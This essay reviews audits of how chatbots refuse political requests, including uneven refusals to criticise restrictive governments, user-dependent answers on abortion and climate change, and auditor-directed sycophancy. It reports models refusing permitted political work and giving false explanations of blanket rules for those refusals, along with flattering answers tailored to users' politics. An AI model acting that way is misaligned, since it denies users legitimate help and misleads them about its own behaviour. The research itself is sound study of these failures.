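The gap is easier to see when the requests concern governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. One of the models was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, but Meta had no role in the research.

The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or seldom enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the researchers picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

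The researchers put every target into seven requests. Two were for political criticism, one a protest flyer and the other a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument that violence against the target was justified and for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. They sent each request to each model five times, which would have produced 14,000 replies, but lost 476 to technical failures, leaving 13,524.

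The definition of refusal was broader than Anthropic's. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal, and so did a limerick with no criticism. For the opinion questions, a balanced account of both sides counted as a refusal unless it ended in a yes or a no, a rule close to Timoneda's. A language model sorted the replies, and its decisions matched human reviewers' on 97 percent of a separate sample of 390.

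The models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and limericks about the five permissive places and 34 percent of requests for those about the five restrictive ones. The table shows the rates for eight of the ten models. The last column gives the share of finished flyers and limericks that would be about permissive places if people asked for equal amounts of criticism of both groups.

| Model | Refusals, permissive | Refusals, restrictive | Share of finished pieces about permissive places |
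|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests, with almost no gap between permissive and restrictive governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused fewer overall but never refused to criticise a permissive government. A user who compared only total refusal rates would have picked Llama as the model less likely to refuse, which would have been the wrong choice for someone protesting against China's government.

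The results also show that a model can rarely refuse requests about American politics and still refuse many others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3 percent of prompts in Anthropic's own test, which covered American politics. In the Oversight Board's test, it refused 16 percent of requests for critical pieces about permissive places and 59 percent of those about restrictive ones. The tests are not directly comparable, because the Board gave its models only a short generic system prompt, while Anthropic used the one it had written for Claude. The tasks also differed, with protest flyers in the Board's test and essays and jokes in Anthropic's.

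Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 percent of the prompts in Anthropic's test, but an average of 47.5 percent of the requests for critical pieces about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US in the Board's test. One possible reason for the higher rate is a trait Anthropic says it has used in training, under which Claude should not generate rhetoric "that could unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. Such a rule would apply to a flyer about any country, so it might explain a high overall rate but not a gap between countries.

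#### Whether the law explains the gap

After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 2.8 to 27, partly because the comparison covers only ten places, even though the researchers collected thousands of replies.

Some results don't fit the legal explanation. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers against President Erdogan of Turkey, a country in the restrictive group. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the critical pieces about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The models may refuse more often when a place is described as politically sensitive in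 their training texts, which would include Taiwan because of its dispute with China. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, and that training data, later adjustments, deliberate restrictions or some combination of these could be responsible.

All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address, through computers located mainly in the United States. A company might restrict criticism of the Thai king for users in Thailand to obey Thai law, but that would not explain refusing a request from Australia.

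The researchers tested the models that companies build products on, with the cloud providers' optional filters switched off. A chatbot based on the same model may refuse more because of its own filters, or less because of different instructions. The Board also warns that its set of prompts is small and that models change often. The exact refusal rates may therefore differ from what someone sees in an app today, but a gap in the underlying model's rates can carry over into many products.

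The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia and get less help with their materials than people protesting about something else. If a chatbot writes an organiser a flyer against Donald Trump but not one against Xi Jinping, passers-by are more likely to be misled than the organiser, who probably knows that people criticise the Chinese government. If organisers rely on such models and don't replace the missing flyers themselves, passers-by will see less criticism of China and may take this as a sign that there is less to criticise or that fewer people care.

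### Reasons that don't match the rule

The chatbots often explained these refusals, and several of the explanations were false. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times for a flyer against Erdogan, it refused four times. In one refusal, it said that it could not create protest materials about specific world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." Yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles.

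The table shows the number of refusals the Oversight Board reports for two of the models, out of five requests for a flyer against each named leader.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, UK | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 |
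| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro also claimed to follow a general rule when it refused to write a flyer against Xi. It said it was a neutral assistant that does not produce protest flyers or content critical of world leaders. However, it wrote flyers against Trump, Charles, Boric, Ishiba, Lai and Erdogan.

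Phan and colleagues give a similar example involving religions. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam, it said it could not help with "a blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered criticisms of particular laws and movements instead. When they made the same request about Christianity, it wrote a long critique of the religion under ten headings, which contradicted the rule it gave in the Islam response. This is one pair, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 makes the distinction.

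Like Alexa's reply about Trump, these explanations give even a careful person reason to believe the wrong rule about what the model refuses. If she concludes from the explanation that the model won't write flyers against any leader, she has no reason to repeat her request with another name, so she is less likely to discover that the model treats leaders differently.

Models also gave legal reasons for refusing. Gemini 3 Pro said it could not criticise the King of Thailand or violate lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. DeepSeek-V3 said that a flyer against the Saudi government might break Saudi law and put people at risk. These laws exist, and people in those countries can be punished under them. But the Australian user had not said she was in either country, and the reply could easily leave her thinking that the flyer would be illegal where she lives.

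The Oversight Board points out that a model's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence of what caused it, so the mentions of lèse-majesté do not prove that a company deliberately built Thai law into its model. Users may be equally wrong to read the explanation as an admission of censorship or as neutral policy.

### Even refusals with uneven opinions

The models showed no such gap between permissive and restrictive places on the other requests. They refused 41 percent of the opinion questions about each group. Of the requests involving violence, they refused 94 percent of those about permissive places and 92 percent of those about restrictive ones.

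Average refusal rates can be similar for permissive and restrictive places even when individual models treat them differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused opinion questions more often when they concerned permissive places, and Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite, so the two partly cancelled out in the average. Grok 4 Fast refused 61 percent of the violent requests about permissive places and 89 percent of those about restrictive ones, although the average rates across all models were almost equal.

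When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that the user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive one. The models' reasoning suggests that the second result often reflected concern about risk rather than approval of repressive governments. The reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of the 232 cases where a model advised against protesting in a restrictive place, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive places.

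Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi. But whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support the authorities in a restrictive place, it opposed doing so, nearly always citing human rights. Someone who asked for both a flyer and an opinion would be unlikely to conclude that the model approved of the Chinese government. She might instead conclude, wrongly, that protesting would be dangerous or improper for her, as it could be for someone in Beijing.

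The answers and refusals of DeepSeek's models both favour China. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable, and both DeepSeek models always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese. A user who is refused a flyer about China's government and then asks for an opinion would get praise without the criticism that could balance it. DeepSeek-R1 was far less positive about Turkey, with only 2 percent of its 56 opinions favourable, so someone who compared the two countries using only its answers would see a difference that comes at least partly from the model.

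## Refusals that depend on who is asking

A chatbot can also answer or refuse the same question depending on who asks it. If two people ask whether abortion should be legal, one might get an opinion and the other a polite account of both sides. Unlike Alexa's users, neither can discover the difference without posing as someone else or seeing someone else's conversation.

Researchers who study hiring discrimination have the same difficulty, since an applicant who hears nothing doesn't know whom the employer called back. So they send employers matching applications under different names. Researchers can test chatbots the same way, using scripted users who ask the same question but differ in one respect, such as language or politics.

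### The language of the question

Language is the easiest of these differences to check, because anyone who speaks two languages can ask the same question in both. Urman and Makhortykh's *The Silence of the LLMs* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now Gemini) and Bing Chat. Timoneda reports that, in this study, Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. A question in English was about eight times as likely to get an answer. If equal numbers of people had asked in each language, 89 percent of those who got answers would have asked in English.

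Noels and colleagues asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. They found that refusals and omissions were mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. A foreign journalist who tested such a model in her own language could conclude that it was fairly open.

Both studies describe systems that companies have since replaced. More recent audits don't show whether the gap remains, because the Oversight Board and Timoneda both ran their 2026 tests only in English.

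### Scripted users with stated politics

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems in a preregistered experiment, meaning he fixed the design before collecting the data. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. On the first three topics, the scripted user held one of five positions, from strongly on one side through undecided to strongly on the other. In some conversations, the user stated no views. He ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user.

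The scripts imitate ordinary chat. In the abortion script, the user says hello, explains that she has to decide how to vote, gives her views over several messages and thanks the system. Then she asks whether abortion should be legal and presses twice for a direct answer. She never says which answer she wants, but her earlier messages contain plenty of clues.

All the refusal rates in this experiment include non-committal answers, but Timoneda counts a reply as a position if the system says that, in its own view, both sides have real merit. Two replies with nearly the same content can therefore fall into different categories. Claude Opus 4.8's 92 percent refusal rate on abortion mostly reflects withheld verdicts rather than tasks left undone, so it is not comparable with the 3 percent that Phan and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.7.

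The table shows how often each system took a position on abortion with users at the two extremes. The last column gives Timoneda's name for each system's behaviour on this topic.

| System | Took a position with strongly conservative users | Took a position with strongly liberal users | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 90% | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 5% | Selective abstainer |
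| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 26% | Conditional engager |
| Grok 4.3 | 14% | 24% | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9% | 31% | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | Abstainer |

An engager answers most people and adapts its position to them. GPT-5.5, for example, refused 7 percent of the questions, and its average answer ranged from a compromise for strong conservatives to "legal in nearly all cases" for strong liberals. An abstainer refuses everyone. A selective abstainer answers some people and refuses others, depending on who is asking. A conditional engager seldom answers but adapts its position when it does. The fifth type gives nearly everyone the same position and appears on settled questions.

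Mistral's refusals depend on the user just as much as Claude's do, although the labels make Claude look like the only system here with this pattern. For each step in the user's politics from strongly conservative towards strongly liberal, Claude's refusal rate rose by about 6 percentage points on average and Mistral's fell by about 6. Mistral's answers leaned liberal whoever was asking, so it gave its opinion most often to the people who already shared it.

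#### Why Claude answered strong conservatives

Claude took a position in 48 of 139 answers (about 35 percent) to strongly conservative users, and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else, including moderate conservatives. A simple preference for the left or the right seems unlikely to explain this pattern, and the script suggests another explanation.

The strongly conservative user ends by saying that abortion should be illegal with no exceptions. In all 50 conversations, Claude took a side in its reply to that message and argued for exceptions such as ectopic pregnancy or rape. It almost never took a side when replying to the other users' closing messages. Claude had already given the strong conservative an opinion before she asked her question, so it may have been continuing a disagreement about exceptions. The moderately conservative user, who wants "real restrictions" rather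 than a total ban, gave Claude less to object to.

The questions about gun control complicate this explanation, because exceptions for rape have nothing to do with guns. After the abortion questions, the same users asked whether people should have free access to guns. Claude took a position in 57 of its answers to the strongly conservative users and 15 of its answers to the strongly liberal ones, out of at most 150 scored answers for each group. Claude could have been responding to the user's politics, or giving an opinion on abortion may have made it more likely to give one on guns. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because every question about guns followed a conversation about abortion.

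Users who got more answers from Claude did not necessarily get more agreement. It gave some strong conservatives a liberal answer and others a conservative one. The users it refused still got an account of the arguments, so they missed little besides Claude's own opinion. The false belief they are most likely to form is that Claude withholds its opinions from everyone.

Comparing replies might not correct that belief. If a strong conservative and a strong liberal each asked Claude once, at the rates in the table there is a 62 percent chance that Claude would refuse both, which would seem to confirm that it treats everyone alike. There is a 33 percent chance that it would answer only the conservative, but the two could easily attribute the difference to how they worded their questions.

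#### Opinions given before the refusal

A chatbot can also convey an opinion before it refuses to answer the direct question. DeepSeek and Mistral refused about three-quarters of the abortion questions, but they had already replied to four messages in which the user gave her views. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored those replies from 0, for a total ban, to 10, for no restrictions. DeepSeek's replies to the last of the four messages averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals, while Mistral's averaged 3.7 and 8.3.

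So a strong conservative could hear DeepSeek support her view, then ask for its opinion and be told that it doesn't take sides. She might then give the earlier support more credit than it deserves, because it seems to come from a neutral source. Auditors who recorded only the last exchange would miss that support and conclude that the system is cautious.

#### Persistence, topic and version

Users who press harder get more answers. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19 percent of its replies to the first question, 95 percent after one push and 97 percent after two. Grok's figures were 9, 32 and 50 percent. Rates pooled across all three replies therefore overstate how often a user who accepts the first refusal gets an answer. If supporters of one side tend to argue with chatbots more, they will get more opinions even from a system that doesn't adjust its replies to their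 politics.

A system's behaviour on one topic doesn't predict its behaviour on another. Claude refused nearly everyone on Catalan independence, with no clear difference between the two sides. Grok took a position in 56 percent of its answers to people who strongly wanted Catalonia to stay in Spain, and in 5 percent of those to people who strongly wanted independence. Its answers favoured staying in Spain for every group, so it told supporters of unity that it agreed with them far more often than it told supporters of independence that it disagreed.

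A new version of a chatbot can also change which users get an answer. Timoneda had saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026. Grok 3 took a position in 13 percent of its answers to moderate conservatives and 29 percent of its answers to moderate liberals. In July, Grok 4.3 did so in 33 percent of its answers to moderate conservatives and 15 percent of its answers to moderate liberals. The February conversations weren't part of the preregistered study and only one model scored them, but they used the same scripts. Nobody can repeat them because Grok 3 is no longer available.

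#### Sceptics about climate change and vaccines

On climate change, the systems mostly told all users that humans are the main cause and that the threat is serious. Only Gemma refused often. It took a position in 52 and 58 percent of its replies to the two groups of sceptics, compared with 96 to 100 percent for other users. When it did answer the sceptics, it stayed close to the scientific consensus. On vaccine safety, Gemma refused 47 percent of the questions from strong sceptics and at most 5 percent of those from anyone else, though a single model scored these replies.

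Gemma therefore withheld the consensus most often from the people who doubted it. An even-handed account of two camps is a fair picture of the dispute over abortion, but on the causes of climate change it can suggest that scientists are split. A sceptic who gets such an account may come away with a less accurate view of the science than someone who gets a plain error message.

But agreeing with sceptics was worse than refusing to answer them. Grok answered every sceptic, but 22 percent of its answers to one group and 31 percent to the other called the warming mostly natural or the threat exaggerated. An audit that counted only refusals would have found no problem with Grok on climate change.

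#### How far to trust the scoring

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified every answer, and both were also among the six systems tested. They agreed on the category in 93.9 percent of cases, and Timoneda excluded the cases where they disagreed. When he recomputed the results using each model's classifications alone, Claude's refusals on abortion still favoured strong conservatives to about the same degree.

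It is less clear whether the non-committal answers were neutral. Before the main study, the researcher had scored 700 answers from an earlier GPT system by hand. The two models later excluded 555 of these, nearly all as refusals and the rest because the models' ratings differed. He had scored 347 of the excluded answers at the exact midpoint and the other 208 slightly towards legal abortion. A reader could therefore pick up a lean from more than a third of the excluded answers.

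### Scoring a refusal as the middle

Anyone calculating a system's average political position has to decide how to treat its refusals. They can score each refusal as 5, the middle of the 0 to 10 scale, on the theory that readers take away the midpoint from a both-sides answer, or they can leave refusals out and average only the positions.

The choice can reverse the conclusion. Timoneda measures how much a system adapts to its users with a slope, the average change in its position for each step between the five kinds of user. A slope of 1 on abortion means strong liberals get answers about four points more permissive than strong conservatives.

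| System and topic | Refused | Slope without refusals | Slope with refusals at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, abortion | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, abortion | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, abortion | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B, climate change | 16% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek took a position in about 16 percent of its answers to strong conservatives, and those positions averaged 0.09, close to a total ban. If the other 84 percent are scored as 5, the average becomes 4.2, which looks like mild caution. But hardly any of the answers were mildly cautious, since most took no position and the few that did favored a near-total ban.

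Scoring Gemma's refusals as 5 out of 10, the midpoint, creates an effect that barely appears in the positions it took. Those positions averaged 9.5 with strong climate sceptics, but Gemma refused nearly half of their questions, and including the refusals lowers the average to about 7.5. An auditor who saw only the lower average would think that Gemma waters down the science for sceptics, when it mostly gave them the full consensus or no position.

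Either method can be right, depending on what readers conclude from a both-sides answer, which this experiment did not measure. If a sceptic concludes that the science is evenly split, then 5 is a reasonable score for what she has learned. But someone who reads a both-sides answer about abortion might keep the opinion she started with. It is therefore safer to report how often each group got a position separately from what the positions were.

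### Comparing only the people who got answers

Leaving refusals out also makes the two groups harder to compare. Claude was much more willing to answer one group than the other, so the conversations in which it took a position with conservatives may differ from those in which it did so with liberals. Comparing the average positions then mixes differences in what Claude says with differences in which conversations it takes a position in.

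Economists face the same problem when they measure how job training affects wages. If a programme helps more people find work, the average wage of those in work includes people who would otherwise have had no wage. Lee (2009) devised a way to calculate how large the resulting distortion could be, and Timoneda applied it to chatbot refusals.

Suppose 100 strong liberals and 100 strong conservatives ask Claude about abortion, and it takes a position with 5 of the liberals and 35 of the conservatives. The method assumes that whenever Claude would answer a liberal, it would also have answered a conservative in the same conversation. On that assumption, 5 of the 35 conservatives match the liberals who got answers, and the other 30 got an answer only because they were conservative. A fair comparison would use only those 5 conservatives, but nobody knows which of the 35 they are.

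So the method calculates the average for conservatives twice, first without the 30 most permissive answers and then without the 30 most restrictive. These are the lowest and highest averages the matching 5 could have, so the true difference between liberals and conservatives must lie between the differences these two averages give.

For Claude, the limits are −0.43 and 4.57 points, so liberals might have got answers more than four points more permissive than conservatives did, or slightly more restrictive ones. The slope of 0.30 in the table is statistically significant by an ordinary test, but the range between these limits includes zero, so the slope is not evidence that Claude adapts its opinion to the user.

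DeepSeek also refused most people, yet its difference is at least 7.8 points. This is because the method discards only 40 percent of the answers in the group it answered more often, compared with 86 percent for Claude, and because nearly all of DeepSeek's answers to strong conservatives were close to zero. GPT-5.5 answered most people at both extremes, and its limits, 3.53 and 3.66, are so close that selection hardly matters.

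The problem affects only the claim about what Claude said. The finding that Claude answered strong conservatives more often is a simple count and needs no such correction. Three answers from one conversation are not independent, but even if each conversation counts only once, a gap of 30 percentage points with 50 conversations per group is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

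### Refusals by stated ideology and race

A second experiment found differences in the opposite direction. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied what they call ideological mimicry, where a model's stated position moves towards the user's. In one part, they gave models a short biography of the user, followed by a question from a national election survey in the United States, Britain or Australia, which the model had to answer with a rating from 1 to 5. The biographies combined three ideologies, ten racial groups, three genders, six ages and five levels of education, giving 2,700 combinations.

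Most of the open models refused fewer than 1 percent of these questions on the first attempt. The table shows the three whose refusal rates differed greatly by the asker's ideology. The last column assumes that equal numbers of conservatives and liberals ask.

| Model | Refusals, conservative | Refusals, neutral | Refusals, liberal | Share of answers that go to liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% | 55% |
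| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% | 53% |

Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals, but it answered most people in both groups, so its answers still divided almost evenly between them. At Claude Opus 4.8's rates on abortion, 88 percent of its positions at the two extremes would go to the conservatives. As with the skew in the evidence, how answers divide between the groups depends more on the answer rates than on the ratio of refusals.

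Neither study shows that Claude favours one side. Opus answered strong conservatives more often, while Haiku refused conservatives more often. They are different models, and one was tested in a long conversation and the other with a biography and a rating scale. Haiku also refused liberals more often than neutral users, so stating any political leaning made a refusal more likely.

The differences by race are even less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 percent of the questions when the biography described an Indigenous person, compared with 25 to 31 percent for the other nine groups. On Gaza, its rate for Indigenous users reached 72 percent. White users were among those it refused least. Llama 4 Scout, from the next generation, refused White users most, at 11.9 percent, with Indigenous users close behind at 11.2 percent. Haiku also refused White users most. A company therefore can't rely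 on tests of an old model to learn how a new one treats different groups.

The refusal rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recorded refusals in 5.4 percent of cases at the first attempt. After they repeated the failed prompts, 41 percent of cases still had no usable rating, mostly because the model wrote an overview of the issue without giving a number. Ratings were missing more often for conservative users (47 percent) than for liberal ones (37 percent). The overviews are in effect non-committal answers, and the difference by ideology became clear only when the researchers looked beyond explicit refusals. They left Gemini out of their analysis of biographies because the missing answers could have distorted it.

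Real users rarely list their demographics, but their wording can reveal their politics. In another part of the study, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The open models switched sides on the issue in about 17 percent of pairs, and the closed models did so in about 4 percent. Nearly every prompt in this part got a usable answer, so the result is about what the models said, not whether they refused. It does show that models can respond to a user's politics even when the user hasn't stated them.

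### The auditor as a user

A model may treat auditors differently from other users. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put questions from opinion surveys to six models. When the prompt didn't describe the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of 500 strongly partisan questions. When the prompt began by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. It rose less, to between 85 and 93 percent, when the asker was introduced as a progressive Democrat.

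One explanation is that the models infer a certain kind of asker from a bare survey question. When the researchers asked them to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of 353 responses named a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers also asked which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, 75 percent of the models' choices were the answer that Democrats favour, much nearer to the 87 percent for a self-described progressive than to the 19 percent for a conservative. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. But telling the models that the asker was a university researcher hardly changed their answers, as one would expect if they had already treated the bare question as a researcher's.

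Their main results are about the positions models take, so they don't show whether models refuse researchers more or less often than other people. Timoneda's conversations come closer to testing this, because some opened with only the question, as many audits do. On Catalan independence, DeepSeek refused 74 percent of these bare questions, counting the two follow-ups. When the user had chatted first, it refused between 18 and 35 percent, depending on the user's views. Claude did the reverse, taking a position in 22 of 124 answers to bare questions, or 18 percent, but in only 10 of 713 answers after a conversation.

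DeepSeek also answered the undecided user far more often than it answered the bare question. So at least part of the difference comes from having a conversation, whatever the user's politics. An audit that used only bare questions would have made DeepSeek look more reluctant to answer, and Claude less reluctant, than they were with the scripted users.

The scripted users also have limits, because they all sent fixed messages whatever the system replied and pressed exactly twice. A real person might change the subject after the first refusal, or might have months of earlier conversations stored in the chatbot's memory. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used single exchanges, and they note that these can't show how a model adapts over a long conversation or with a lasting memory of the user. If the chatbot remembers a user, even asking the question again in a new conversation might not show that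 user what a stranger would get.

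## When refusing one claim and granting its counterclaim is justified

Few people would blame a chatbot for refusing to write a news article reporting that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election, even if it would write the same article with Joe Biden as the winner. The two requests differ by one name, but only the Biden article describes what happened. Auditors who use paired prompts usually count it as a fault when a chatbot grants one request and refuses its opposite. That seems right when the requests are for opposing campaign slogans.

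### The case for refusing equally

Equal refusal is an attractive standard because a developer can follow it without deciding who is right. A company whose chatbot serves people of every political opinion has no obvious authority to rule on rent control for all of them. An auditor can also check whether the chatbot argued both positions on minimum wages without knowing whether they reduce employment.

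The standard of treating mirror-image requests alike also protects users from biases the developer hasn't noticed. A company that refuses claims it considers false or harmful will sometimes be wrong. If most of its staff share a political outlook, most of these mistakes will probably favour the same side, and users will mostly lose access to the other side's arguments.

*Poli-Bias* defines political even-handedness as applying comparable standards of accuracy, charitable interpretation, helpfulness and scrutiny to competing viewpoints. A chatbot can apply the same standards to two opposing requests and still refuse only one. A paired audit compares only the outcomes, so an unequal pair is a reason to ask for an explanation. A good explanation has to be based on a difference between the requests other than the side they take.

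### Settled claims and their denials

Refusing one claim and granting its counterclaim is most obviously justified when the first is false and the second true, or when nearly all the evidence supports the second. To keep their politics out of this judgment, developers could check whether the question has already been answered by a method that both sides accept in other cases, such as a certified vote count or repeated measurement.

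The company has to apply this test itself, and it can make mistakes. Suppose it lists 100 claims as settled and is right about 95 of them. Its chatbot will then refuse to argue against five claims that are wrong or still open. Users can't tell which five they are, and the chatbot won't give them the arguments that could expose the mistakes.

Even when the developer is right about a claim, a user learns little from a bare refusal except that the chatbot won't argue the other side. Suppose a chatbot refuses to argue against 90 percent of well-supported claims, but also against 60 percent of poorly supported ones because its developer finds them too sensitive to question. A refusal is then only 1.5 times as likely when the claim is well supported. A user who thought a claim was 50 percent likely to be well supported should raise that to 60 percent after a refusal, which is still too low for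 a settled claim.

A user who asks a chatbot for the best case that NASA staged the Moon landings would learn more from that case, together with what is wrong with it, than from a refusal. The chatbot might say that the astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars, then explain that the cameras were set for brightly lit ground, with exposures too short to capture stars. The user can check this with her own camera at night. If the chatbot refused, she would have no answer when she came across the argument elsewhere, and she might remember that the chatbot wouldn't discuss it. Psychologists call preparing people for misleading arguments in this way "inoculation", and it has had some success against misinformation about climate change.

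The developer can still have the chatbot refuse to write a fake news report about a staged moon landing. A debater or history teacher who needs to understand the claim can get an analysis of it, and only someone who wants to pass it off as true loses out. So the exception for settled claims justifies refusing certain kinds of request, but not the whole subject.

### How equal answers can mislead

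Merely presenting a weak case can make it look stronger than it is. Media critics call it "false balance" when a report presents two sides as equals even though nearly all the experts agree with one. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this misleads people who also have the exact figures. He showed 402 Americans one of four statements on which a panel of leading economists had voted.

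| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why median US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

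Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read short comments from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and knew that Koehler had chosen one from each side. The comments clearly made people see less agreement among the economists on the first two statements, but made little difference on the last two. People who read the comments were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy.

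Koehler asked these participants how likely it was that two economists picked at random would share an opinion. They could work out the answer from the percentages they had, which give about 87 percent for the carbon tax. The comments still made them distinguish less sharply between the statements with a consensus and those without. When Koehler asked how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, however, the effect was too small to rule out chance.

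He found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten films had received, and estimated its overall score out of 100. In the experiment with the largest effect, people who also read and rated the most positive and most negative reviews gave the good films an average of 84, compared with 89 from those who saw only the counts. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. In the other two experiments, where nobody had to rate the reviews, the good films' scores were only about two points lower. Koehler suggests that the effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, where readers may notice the quotations more than the figures.

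In *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*, an account of his own research, the University of Waterloo's Koehler describes how news organisations such as the BBC try to avoid false balance by quoting both sides and saying where most expert opinion lies. They call this "weight of evidence" reporting. Earlier studies found that it reduces the distortion false balance causes, but even the most precise version possible didn't remove the distortion completely for Koehler's participants.

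If someone asks a chatbot what economists think of carbon taxes, giving each side one paragraph would mislead them. It would suggest an even split, when 98 percent of the panel members who took a side agreed with the statement. Gemma's both-sides answers to climate sceptics could mislead people in the same way.

Koehler's findings are weaker evidence against presenting the best case for a denial together with its faults. He showed people dissenting comments without rebuttals, so he didn't test whether an argument does as much damage when the next sentence explains its flaw. He also measured people's perceptions of expert opinion rather than their own views, and he avoided subjects on which they were likely to have strong opinions.

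### Equal refusals about the 2020 election

Refusing both sides equally can mislead people too. In June 2024, WIRED asked Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot who had won the 2020 US presidential election. According to *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'* (2024), an account of the test on the opinion site PJ Media, Gemini replied, "I'm still learning how to answer this question." Copilot said it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested a Bing search. Neither answered when WIRED asked whether Biden had won.

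Google and Microsoft had chosen to be cautious about elections in general. The Decoder's *Google and Microsoft rightly lack confidence in their AI chatbots* reports that Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide. Microsoft planned to send some election questions to its search engine while it improved its AI for the 2024 election. Copilot had already given false information about elections, so Microsoft had reason to worry. But a chatbot is much more likely to be wrong about where to vote next week than about who won four years ago.

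A chatbot that refuses to confirm that either Biden or Trump won the 2020 election would pass a paired audit, because it treats both claims the same way. But Biden won, so the refusal withholds only a true answer. Users who already believed that Biden had won didn't need the confirmation, but those who believed that Trump had won were not corrected.

The refusal can also make a settled result look open. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to name the winner in 95 percent of elections with a clear result, but in only 20 percent of those still in real doubt. A refusal is then 16 times as likely when the result is in doubt. If she initially saw a 10 percent chance that nobody had properly established who won in 2020, one refusal should raise it to 64 percent. A user who knew that Gemini refused to discuss any election would have stayed at 10 percent, because the refusal would not have been evidence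 about 2020 in particular. But Gemini's reply referred to "this question" and did not indicate that the rule was general.

Copilot's later behaviour was inconsistent. On 13 September 2024, according to a San Diego State University page, it replied that there was no evidence that anyone had stolen the election from Trump. In early 2025, Windows Central's *Microsoft says ChatGPT is not better than Copilot* reported that Copilot was refusing to give basic information about elections.

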